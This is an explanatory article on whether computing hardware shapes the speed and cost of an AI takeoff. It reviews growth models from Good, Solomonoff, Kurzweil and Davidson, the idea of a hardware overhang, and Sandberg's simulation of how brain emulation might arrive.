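# Does the underlying computing technology determine how fast and how costly an AI takeoff would be?

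## How hardware enters a forecast of AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability at important work to ability far beyond it. A takeoff that lasted months would be fast, and one that lasted decades would be slow. Its cost is what developers spend during it on chips, buildings and electricity. Forecasters disagree about both speed and cost, and much of the disagreement concerns the substrate, the physical technology that does the computing. Nearly all AI today runs on silicon transistors. Researchers are also trying to compute with light, quantum devices and living neurons, and some forecasts depend heavily on whether they succeed.

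The idea of a takeoff is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Chalmers 2010, *The Singularity*), and an "intelligence explosion" would then be certain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term a little more modestly, for a sharp, AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Good's argument doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, and Chalmers adds that the machine need not even be a classical computer. Hardware matters to a forecast because it affects how long each redesign takes and who can afford it, which Good's argument leaves open.

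People often call the same event "the singularity", which is confusing because the word has several senses. Loosely, it means change too fast for anyone to foresee what lies beyond it. Chalmers uses it for Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict mathematical sense, it means growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. The standard example, from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, is about hardware. Suppose AI systems doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become infinite, but such a model is useful for the period before it breaks down.

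Takeoff forecasts also differ in when they define takeoff as starting and ending. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A three-year takeoff by Davidson's definition could therefore be over before a takeoff by Bostrom's definition has begun.

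### Compute and what it buys

Compute is computing power, measured either as a rate (operations per second) or as the total number of operations a task uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. AI developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, and a language model does this by reading and producing text in small chunks called tokens. Much of the hardware can do either job. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it. Forecasters call such spare capacity a hardware overhang.

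Price-performance is how much computing one dollar buys, usually in FLOP per dollar. It rises when a chip gets faster at the same price, and equally when the same chip gets cheaper. Better algorithms have a similar effect, since they let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. To put hardware and software on one scale, Davidson multiplies them together:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

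If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, effective compute doubles without anyone buying a chip. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson then treats takeoff as a gap in effective compute. The 2023 report's best guess was that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute in training than 20% automation does. In a simple version of the model, where AI doesn't help with the research, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. Both numbers are open to dispute, but the division makes it easy to see how much of the growth a forecaster expects from hardware.

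### Five quantities

Hardware can affect a takeoff through the stock of compute in place when capable AI arrives, the growth rate of that stock, the delay in each round of improvement, the physical ceiling, and the cost of running one AI worker. "AI worker" here means enough AI running to do the work of one human professional.

The stock of existing chips, which is already paid for, affects the speed of a takeoff by limiting how much AI labour a developer can put to work in the first weeks, before anyone has time to build more. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs, so the world total overstates what any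 one developer could devote to AI research.

A developer can get more compute by spending more or by buying better chips, so growth in compute affects both the speed and the cost of a takeoff. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The training of leading language models better shows how much growth comes from spending and how much from better chips. Training compute for these models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and training cost 3.5-fold, while chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together, the increases in cost and performance per dollar imply that compute would grow about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the observed rate. The periods do not quite match, but on a logarithmic scale something like three quarters of the increase has come from larger budgets. At 49% a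 year, better chips alone would take about 23 years to cross Davidson's four orders of magnitude.

Hardware delays affect how fast a takeoff can be. In an intelligence explosion, each AI helps build a better successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, whereas a hardware improvement has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures. If each generation doubled some measure of capability, two-year generations would allow five doublings in a decade, a 32-fold gain, while three-month generations, about the length of a long training run today, would allow forty doublings, a roughly trillion-fold gain.

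Hardware might well reach a limit before it improves a trillionfold. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless improvement, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limit. Ord says that a growth curve that looks explosive may turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a maximum. A limit many orders of magnitude above today's machines would leave room for a very fast takeoff, while a limit just above them could end one early. The limit also affects cost, because once price-performance stops improving, a developer who wants more compute has to pay for more of the same hardware. An argument about the limits of silicon does not settle where the limits of physics lie, since the two are different.

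The last quantity is the cost of one AI worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) compares a software engineer, who might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, which could do the same work for $1 to $10. This quantity mainly affects how costly a takeoff would be, but it also affects speed when money is the limiting factor, because halving the cost of a worker doubles the number that a fixed budget can run. The price of AI has been falling far faster than chips improve. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year for a fixed level of performance, depending on the test. Chips account for a gain of only 1.49-fold a year, so most of the decline must come from something else,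 and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of it to software.

### Counting AI workers

A single division connects these quantities:

AI workers = compute ÷ compute per worker

Ord writes the same relation as L = CA, where L is labour, C is compute and A is the efficiency of the AI, so a higher A means less compute per worker.

In a hypothetical example, a developer owns chips that perform 10^21 operations per second, and one human-equivalent worker needs 10^15. The chips could then run 10^21 / 10^15 = 10^6, or one million, workers at once.

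Now suppose a manufacturer releases a chip that provides the same computing power at a tenth of the price. The developer's original budget would then buy 10^22 operations per second, enough for ten million workers. The original chips could also run ten million workers if researchers found an algorithm that cut the computation each worker needs tenfold, to 10^14 operations per second.

The two improvements are equal on paper, but the developer can load the new algorithm onto chips it already owns, perhaps within weeks, without buying new hardware. Before the developer can use the new chip, engineers have to finish the design, a factory has to make it in volume, and somebody has to build and power a data center for it. The developer also has to spend the whole budget a second time. If it kept the old chips running too, it would have eleven million workers in total. The chip is still useful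 because the gains multiply. A developer with both improvements would have a hundred million workers, and every later improvement in software would multiply that larger number.

The least certain number in the example is 10^15, a common guess at the computing rate of a human brain. Nobody knows whether an AI worker needs that much, far more or far less. Epoch AI did this division for OpenAI, which by their estimate had about 10^25 operations a day available for inference in 2025, and got around 100,000 workers. They also made an estimate from tokens. GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, and a person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 in an eight-hour day, which would mean 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens,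 which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues get about 20 million with a similar method and allow a factor of ten either way.

The choice of method alone changes the estimate by a factor of seventy, from 100,000 to 7 million. Chips that improve by 49% a year would take more than ten years to make that much difference. For estimating how much AI labour a data centre could supply, better evidence on how much computing power one AI worker needs is probably more useful than the specification of the next chip.

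The compute side of the division also has problems, because operations per second do not fully describe a chip. Running a large model also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another, and in 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index that takes both into account. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, by this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast that counts only operations would have missed much of that growth.

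A million workers also differ from one worker who thinks a million times faster. Phil Trammell argued for Epoch AI in July 2026 that progress may stall because it is difficult to divide research among millions of workers and combine their results. A developer can often run fewer copies at higher speed instead. The 2025 scenario in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has a leading company running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its compute. The size of the workforce alone doesn't determine how much faster research goes. To estimate that, economists use a measure called the returns to research effort.

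Forecasters who stress different parts of this arithmetic reach different views of hardware, and five views dominate the debate. Some expect computing to keep getting cheaper whatever the device, with a new substrate replacing each one that reaches its limits. Others think the speed of takeoff depends on which ingredient arrives last, so that if the software breakthrough came late, the chips it needed would already exist. Those who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion believe that better algorithms, data and code are enough on today's chips. Sceptics of a fast takeoff often reply that silicon is close to its physical limits, which will hold back progress. Enthusiasts for optical, quantum or biological machines argue that a new kind of computer would make takeoff both fast and cheap.

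## The view that computing keeps getting cheaper whatever the device

Computing has been getting cheaper for more than a century, through several complete changes of technology. Some forecasters therefore treat the falling price as a property of computing in general that hardly depends on the device. This view lets them estimate when human-level hardware will become affordable without knowing what technology the next computers will use.

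### Five technologies on one curve

The best-known version of the argument comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 bought in each of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines span five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, such as those used in the 1890 US census, relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

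Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argues that the overall trend continues because engineers move to a new technology as improvement in the old one slows. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits were the obvious next step, with optical, DNA and quantum computing as further candidates.

The points on his graph also curve upwards, even on a scale where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. To explain this, Kurzweil lets V stand for computing power per dollar and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to the computing in use, because engineers design new computers with the help of old ones. That alone gives ordinary exponential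 growth. But spending on computing, N, has also been rising exponentially, so knowledge grows in proportion to N × V, and the growth rate itself then rises exponentially. The result is a double exponential. (The formula Kurzweil prints for it actually simplifies to an exponential in t², but his assumptions do give a double exponential.)

Cheap computing only matters to a takeoff if it leads to capable AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that it does, because AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. To estimate how much speed they would need, he started with the retina, which seems to detect edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.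 The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second. Some of the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that, but nobody was going to use a $20 million machine just to imitate one person. Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

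Moravec reports that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, because research budgets shrank and more groups shared them. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. This history fits his claim that hardware limits AI progress, but it also shows that three decades of falling prices did little for AI while nobody was paying for more powerful machines.

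The $1,000 threshold is harder to defend. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* points out that $1,000 hardware equivalent to a human brain, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour, far less than its work would earn. Katja Grace (2015) calculated that, on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, such hardware had cost less per hour than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009, yet no robot revolution had followed. Either the brain does much more computing than Moravec thought, or cheap hardware was not enough without the right software.

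### When computers improve computers

Kurzweil's model already has a feedback loop, but people are still in it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen if AI joined the research community. He supposed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years, and that AI equal in capacity to all human computer scientists would cut this to two. Ord simplifies this to the series of ever-faster doublings described earlier, whose total time is

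S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

If the first doubling in speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …. Halving every term gives the same series without the first 2, so S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4 years. The first three doublings take three and a half years and make computers eight times as fast. The tenth would take about a day and a half, which seems too short for any known way of making chips.

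Solomonoff's own model is less tidy, and it includes money. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c, where A = (ln 2)/4

In the first equation, the community gains researchers as fast as the budget can buy them, and in the second, prices fall faster as the community grows. Together they give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because of the c² term, a community twice as large eventually grows four times as fast, and c reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years if R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices would buy AI equal to the whole human community. It takes 11 years with a tenth of the spending and about 21 with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold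 makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

Solomonoff saw the critical assumption as being that those prices would keep falling. Progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but wrote that for those nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

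The date is also sensitive to the strength of the feedback. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n) and found that x becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 delays it to time 10, and an exponent of 1 gives an ordinary exponential with no singularity. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. According to Ord, he thought it more plausible that growth is proportional to x log x, which gives the double exponential he saw in his data. A double exponential eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

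### Davidson's model

Later modellers still assumed that the trend continues through changes of device, but they stopped listing the devices. Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy represents all hardware progress as the improvement in price-performance per dollar of research.

In his model, Davidson assumes that companies and governments recognize AI's value once it can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and the largest training run uses a fast-growing share of those chips until that share reaches a cap.

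Davidson compared past spending on hardware research with past gains in FLOP per dollar, and estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending had doubled FLOP per dollar about five times. If annual spending grew 17% a year after the wake-up, FLOP per dollar would double in about three years at first and faster later. He treats software the same way. Each doubling of software research spending doubles software efficiency only about 1.25 times, but spending grows faster, and efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years.

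AI could also speed up the research that makes computing cheaper. If AI takes over a fraction f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f). Abundant AI labour increases the gain, but Davidson's best guess is that the remaining human tasks limit it to about 1/(1 − f)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research between two and eight times as fast. Equipment also limits the gain. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

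With human investment alone, the full model took about 12 years to go from 20% to 100% automation. Adding AI automation cut this to about five years. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values, and got a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. His own estimate, after adjusting for what the model left out, was also three years, but with a wider range. He gave a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

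Davidson's model applies the figure of five doublings whatever the device. The figure comes from past improvements in chips, so applying it to the future assumes that whatever technology comes next will improve as much in response to research spending as chips did. Davidson doesn't claim to know what that technology will be. He lists the model's neglect of delays as a limitation, and in a footnote to his full *Takeoff speeds report* he warns that heavy demand for AI could push chip prices back up.

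The 2023 estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Another author's update of the model, *takeoff speeds update*, predicts full automation around 2030. It uses more recent data in which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. At 12-fold a year, Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would take less than four years to cross even if AI did not help with research. Davidson has since turned to software. As Ord describes it, Davidson's 2026 work with colleagues models AI that makes itself more computationally efficient, and that kind of growth can become explosive even if the supply of chips barely changes.

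### The trend since 2001

The long-run data support faster-than-exponential growth. An analysis quoted in *singularity as phase transition* (2011) examined six trends in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. It rejected a plain exponential for all six. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted the data better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not. The hyperbola's good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future, since the curve must stop fitting before that date.

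By then an important part of the trend, called Dennard scaling, had already broken down. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues had described why transistors could shrink without chips running hotter. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by a factor k, each transistor can switch k times as fast while using 1/k² of the power and 1/k² of the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This stopped working around 2005 because transistors leaked too much current at still lower voltages. Chips went on gaining transistors, but *Transformative AI and Compute* shows that the speed of ordinary processors did not keep pace.

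Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. AI researchers moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once, and then to more specialised chips such as Google's TPU. Neural networks suit these chips because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, whose parts can be calculated independently. Software that cannot be divided up this way gained much less. *Transformative AI and Compute* borrows the idea of a fast lane for applications with enough demand to justify their own chips, and a slow lane for everything else.

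This episode counts against the expectation that progress would stop when Dennard scaling ended. But GPUs and TPUs are both silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology on Kurzweil's list, so it isn't a clear case of one substrate replacing another. The trend continued for AI because engineers rearranged the transistors to suit one very valuable kind of calculation, and they may not be able to repeat much of that gain.

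The current rate of 49% a year is also well below what Kurzweil's curve implies. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* derives this rate by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, and gives a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At 49%, price-performance doubles about every 1.7 years, whereas the formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century gives a doubling time of under 11 months for 2025. Three years is a short period, and progress was uneven. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the rate is about the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year, whereas yearly doubling would have made it 512 times as cost-effective.

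A slower trend also makes forecasts more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's figure, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's. The two estimates led to forecasts less than eight years apart when computers doubled in power every year, but lead to forecasts about 13 years apart at growth of 49% a year. The average AI chip sold in late 2025 offered about 1.8 × 10^14 eight-bit operations a second for $1,000, which is enough to reach Moravec's figure but only about a hundredth of Kurzweil's.

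### Will there be a sixth technology?

Five technologies give only four transitions, a small sample, and Kurzweil chose his machines with hindsight. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the picture of steady progress with occasional interruptions, and sees instead a few fragile and improbable victories that human stupidity and greed could still undo. A new technology can also work without replacing the old one. After jets replaced propellers on long-distance airliners, many people expected supersonic aircraft to replace subsonic jets. Concorde worked but was too expensive to run, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

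The usual reply is that computing is different because growing demand pays for successor technologies. Moravec writes that in the mid-1970s engineers published many articles explaining why chips were near their limits. Details on a chip were approaching the wavelength of the light used to print them, and heat was becoming a problem. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and the industry paid to develop them once it needed them. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way", he concluded. Davidson's figures support the same view. In 2023 the world was spending less than $100 billion a year on hardware research, and the cumulative total was growing by only about 5% a year, so there was plenty of room to spend more.

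I. J. Good's feedback argument would strengthen this reply, since AI could do some of the research. But in the 1970s money helped overcome silicon's problems, which is weaker evidence that money could produce a replacement for silicon. Demand also affects the price of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and still cost $26,000 in 2025, and that Google gets about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar from its TPU v6e, partly because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. At 49% a year, performance per dollar would take more than two years to improve that much.

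Computing could also keep getting cheaper for a while after transistors stop improving, even if no successor replaces them. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises, describes how price-performance might improve 144-fold in about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute only a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from economics, because when designs stop changing, manufacturers can spread their research costs over more years, charge less, and benefit from larger production runs. Cotra called the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model, and she expected progress to level off eventually.

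How much this trend matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If price-performance kept rising 49% a year, on whatever device, a dollar would buy about 3.3 times as much computing at the end of a three-year takeoff as at the start. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling much faster, 5- to 10-fold every year. In a three-year takeoff, a sixth technology would therefore make little difference unless AI greatly accelerated hardware research. Over 20 years, the slow end of Davidson's range, growth of 49% a year would multiply price-performance nearly 3,000-fold, and a forecaster would have good reason to question which technology could deliver that gain.

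## The view that takeoff speed depends on which ingredient arrives last

Human-level AI needs both cheap computing and software that makes good use of it, and the two could arrive decades apart. In 2010 Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute (a non-profit that studied advanced AI), and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that takeoff should begin gradually if hardware arrives last but should be abrupt if software does. By "singularity" they mean Good's intelligence explosion, not infinite growth.

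### Hardware last or software last

Shulman and Sandberg start from the hardware argument of Moravec, Solomonoff and others, which Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, breaks into three premises:

1. Moore's law will make processors with human-level power cheap by about 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, somebody will use them to build human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

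If all three hold, the explosion comes by 2070. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) gives a slightly faster version, with two decades for the second step and human-level AI before 2060.

Sandberg found the first premise quite plausible and the third moderately so, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attack the second, because having a powerful computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Sandberg's evidence on this is mixed. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often produced bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less.

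AI may have been delayed because it needed a few rare ideas that had to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because each experiment takes time and its results determine what to try next. If so, software could lag far behind hardware.

Suppose the software is ready before the hardware. Researchers will build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer, so the first one will need roughly the biggest machine available. They will have little capacity left to run a second copy, and the AI workforce can grow only as fast as they get more hardware. If the software arrives last, computers will have kept improving long after they became powerful enough to run a human-level AI. The developer can use this surplus, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies, or a few very fast ones, almost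 immediately.

Suppose a project's budget just covers the hardware for one human-level AI in the year such hardware first becomes good enough. If the software is ready by then, the project starts with one AI worker. If price-performance improves 49% a year, as it has recently, the same budget buys hardware for two workers after 1.7 years and for about 54 after ten. If the software takes another twenty years, the same budget buys hardware for nearly 3,000 workers on the first day. The hardware for each worker would cost about a three-thousandth as much, so a takeoff delayed by software would be both sudden and cheap.

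Shulman and Sandberg therefore expect early singularities to be softer. An optimist about software should expect an early explosion that at first grows no faster than Moore's law, and a pessimist should expect a late, sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth explosion. He considered a sharp one dangerous because it could follow years of disappointing results, when few people would be prepared and whoever came first would gain a large advantage. Slowing Moore's law would reduce the hardware overhang, but he doubted anyone would want to slow it.

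The software-last case depends on AI research being hard to divide among many people. But if it is, Trammell's worry about dividing it among millions of AI workers also applies. Using a few faster copies instead would avoid that problem, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### The same question for brain emulation

The economist Robin Hanson had already made a similar case about whole brain emulation, scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that designing intelligence from scratch is extremely hard, so computers reach human-level power long before anyone can program them to think. In his scenario, neuroscientists then learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells, without understanding how the whole works. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer,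 which an engineer can do without knowing how the program works.

Because the computers already exist, the change is sharp. Emulations would be productive workers from the start, with no childhood or training, and their numbers could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them and investors would pay for it. Hanson adds that delaying emulation would make the change sharper. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first emulations would run faster and cost less to copy, and a few early ones might fill most of the jobs. By contrast, Hanson thought that a delayed breakthrough in building things atom by atom would probably be less sudden, since ordinary manufacturing would have partly caught up.

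*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012) lists three technologies that emulation needs: fast parallel computers, scanners with fine spatial and chemical resolution, and good models of every type of brain cell. If computing power arrives last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone will be able to see human emulation coming. If scanning arrives last, a few scanned brains may become the templates for a great many emulations. If the cell models arrive last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress. Hanson has also argued that a late burst of insight is the most likely route to an unexpected transition. Bostrom also thinks the order in which the technologies arrive affects how much warning people would get, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to his book.

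*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) describes a transition in which cost is the main obstacle. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. The first emulation to work is very expensive because its builders have copied as much detail as they can afford. They then look for shortcuts to make it cheaper. Hanson doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. *Billion Dollar Bots* (Miller, 2008) imagines a group with $300 million renting about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, just to show that its emulation works. The emulation might think at a tenth of human speed, but anyone could work out from Moore's law that cheap ones were coming. Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions on a race, so the transition might not be calm even with years of warning.

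Shulman replied that even an expensive first emulation could lead to an explosion. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, lets s be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the hardware available to the project, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Efficiency e rises as knowledge s accumulates. If e were proportional to s, knowledge would grow exponentially, and ten times as much hardware would cut the doubling time to a tenth. Shulman argues that a project could get that much hardware without waiting for new chips. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, a government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms. On this view, the hardware-last case leads to a soft takeoff only while nobody moves computers from other work to AI.

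### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order is. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and looks at the spread of results. In each run, emulation arrives when the last of its ingredients does:

arrival = the latest of T(hardware), T(scanning) and T(neuroscience)

To find the hardware date, Sandberg randomly samples the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, which determines the computing power required, C. The computing budget, B, lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely. He then fits an S-curve to historical data on computing power per dollar, M(t), resampling the data each time to vary the curve. Hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C. Serious scanning research starts within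 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Neuroscience starts at the same time but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to predict it.

He ran 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last ingredient to arrive in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all scenarios, emulation never arrived because computers levelled off before they were good enough.

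Sandberg also calculated an overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware could run on the day emulation becomes possible. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price would start to compete with human workers. When hardware is last, the overshoot has to lie between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation. If that emulation needs $1 billion of hardware, for example, the overshoot is 0.001. When scanning or neuroscience is last, computers may have been good enough for years, and the overshoot can be enormous. The densest half of the scenarios had overshoots below 1,000, but the upper quartile reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16.

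That tail deserves little weight. It comes from runs in which the brain is easy to simulate and computers improve enormously before the breakthrough. In the top 5% of Sandberg's hardware curves, a dollar buys at least 3 × 10^52 instructions a second in 2100. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer working at that limit. He says it is unclear how plausible the extreme cases are.

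The results also depend on which price history he uses. He uses data from Koh and Magee in the main run and an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus in an appendix. In another appendix, he replaces the S-curve with an exponential that never levels off.

| | Koh and Magee, S-curve | Nordhaus, S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
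| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | seldom |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | never happens |

Changing the data makes neuroscience replace hardware as the most common bottleneck, so the shares are weak evidence about the real odds. Hanson's *Computing cost floor soon*, which discusses an earlier version of the model that used the Nordhaus figures, objects that under the S-curve the cost of computing permanently stops falling within a few decades, while it is still far above the cost of a biological brain. Hanson also finds it strange that project budgets never grow, which would seem to require that the economy stops growing too. But replacing the S-curve with an exponential fit, which has no limit, delays emulation by about 50 years, because the fit follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster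 improvement after 2000. Sandberg calls the model largely a combination of his own guesses and recommends treating its predictions with a lot of skepticism.

The simulation is more useful for checking whether early singularities are softer. In the main run, the hardware-limited cases tended to come later than the others, so the early arrivals often had an overshoot. This is partly because Sandberg assumed that scanning and neuroscience research would start within 30 years, and partly because some emulations were so demanding that computers only just became powerful enough to run them. With the exponential fit, emulation usually came late and with mild overshoots, which is the late, smooth transition that had seemed hard to defend in 2010. Such a transition makes sense if minds need far more computing than expected, or if computers improve slowly. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention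 to which ingredient arrives last than to the date.

Hardware-limited emulation would also be expensive to run. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, one emulation needed much more energy than a human brain uses, and in some it needed more than the world's electricity production. In the late, neuroscience-limited cases, decades of improvement in chip efficiency made emulations very cheap to power.

### Which branch has deep learning followed?

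Emulation now looks unlikely to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that it could probably mature in time only under a global moratorium on AI, which the author doesn't expect. Emulation also suits this kind of argument unusually well, because a nearly finished emulation is almost useless. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes Hanson agreeing with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that there is a very sharp threshold in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves. Deep learning, which trains the large neural networks behind today's AI, has no such threshold. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems could complete only seconds-long research tasks in 2023, and the best now complete some that take human experts hours or days.

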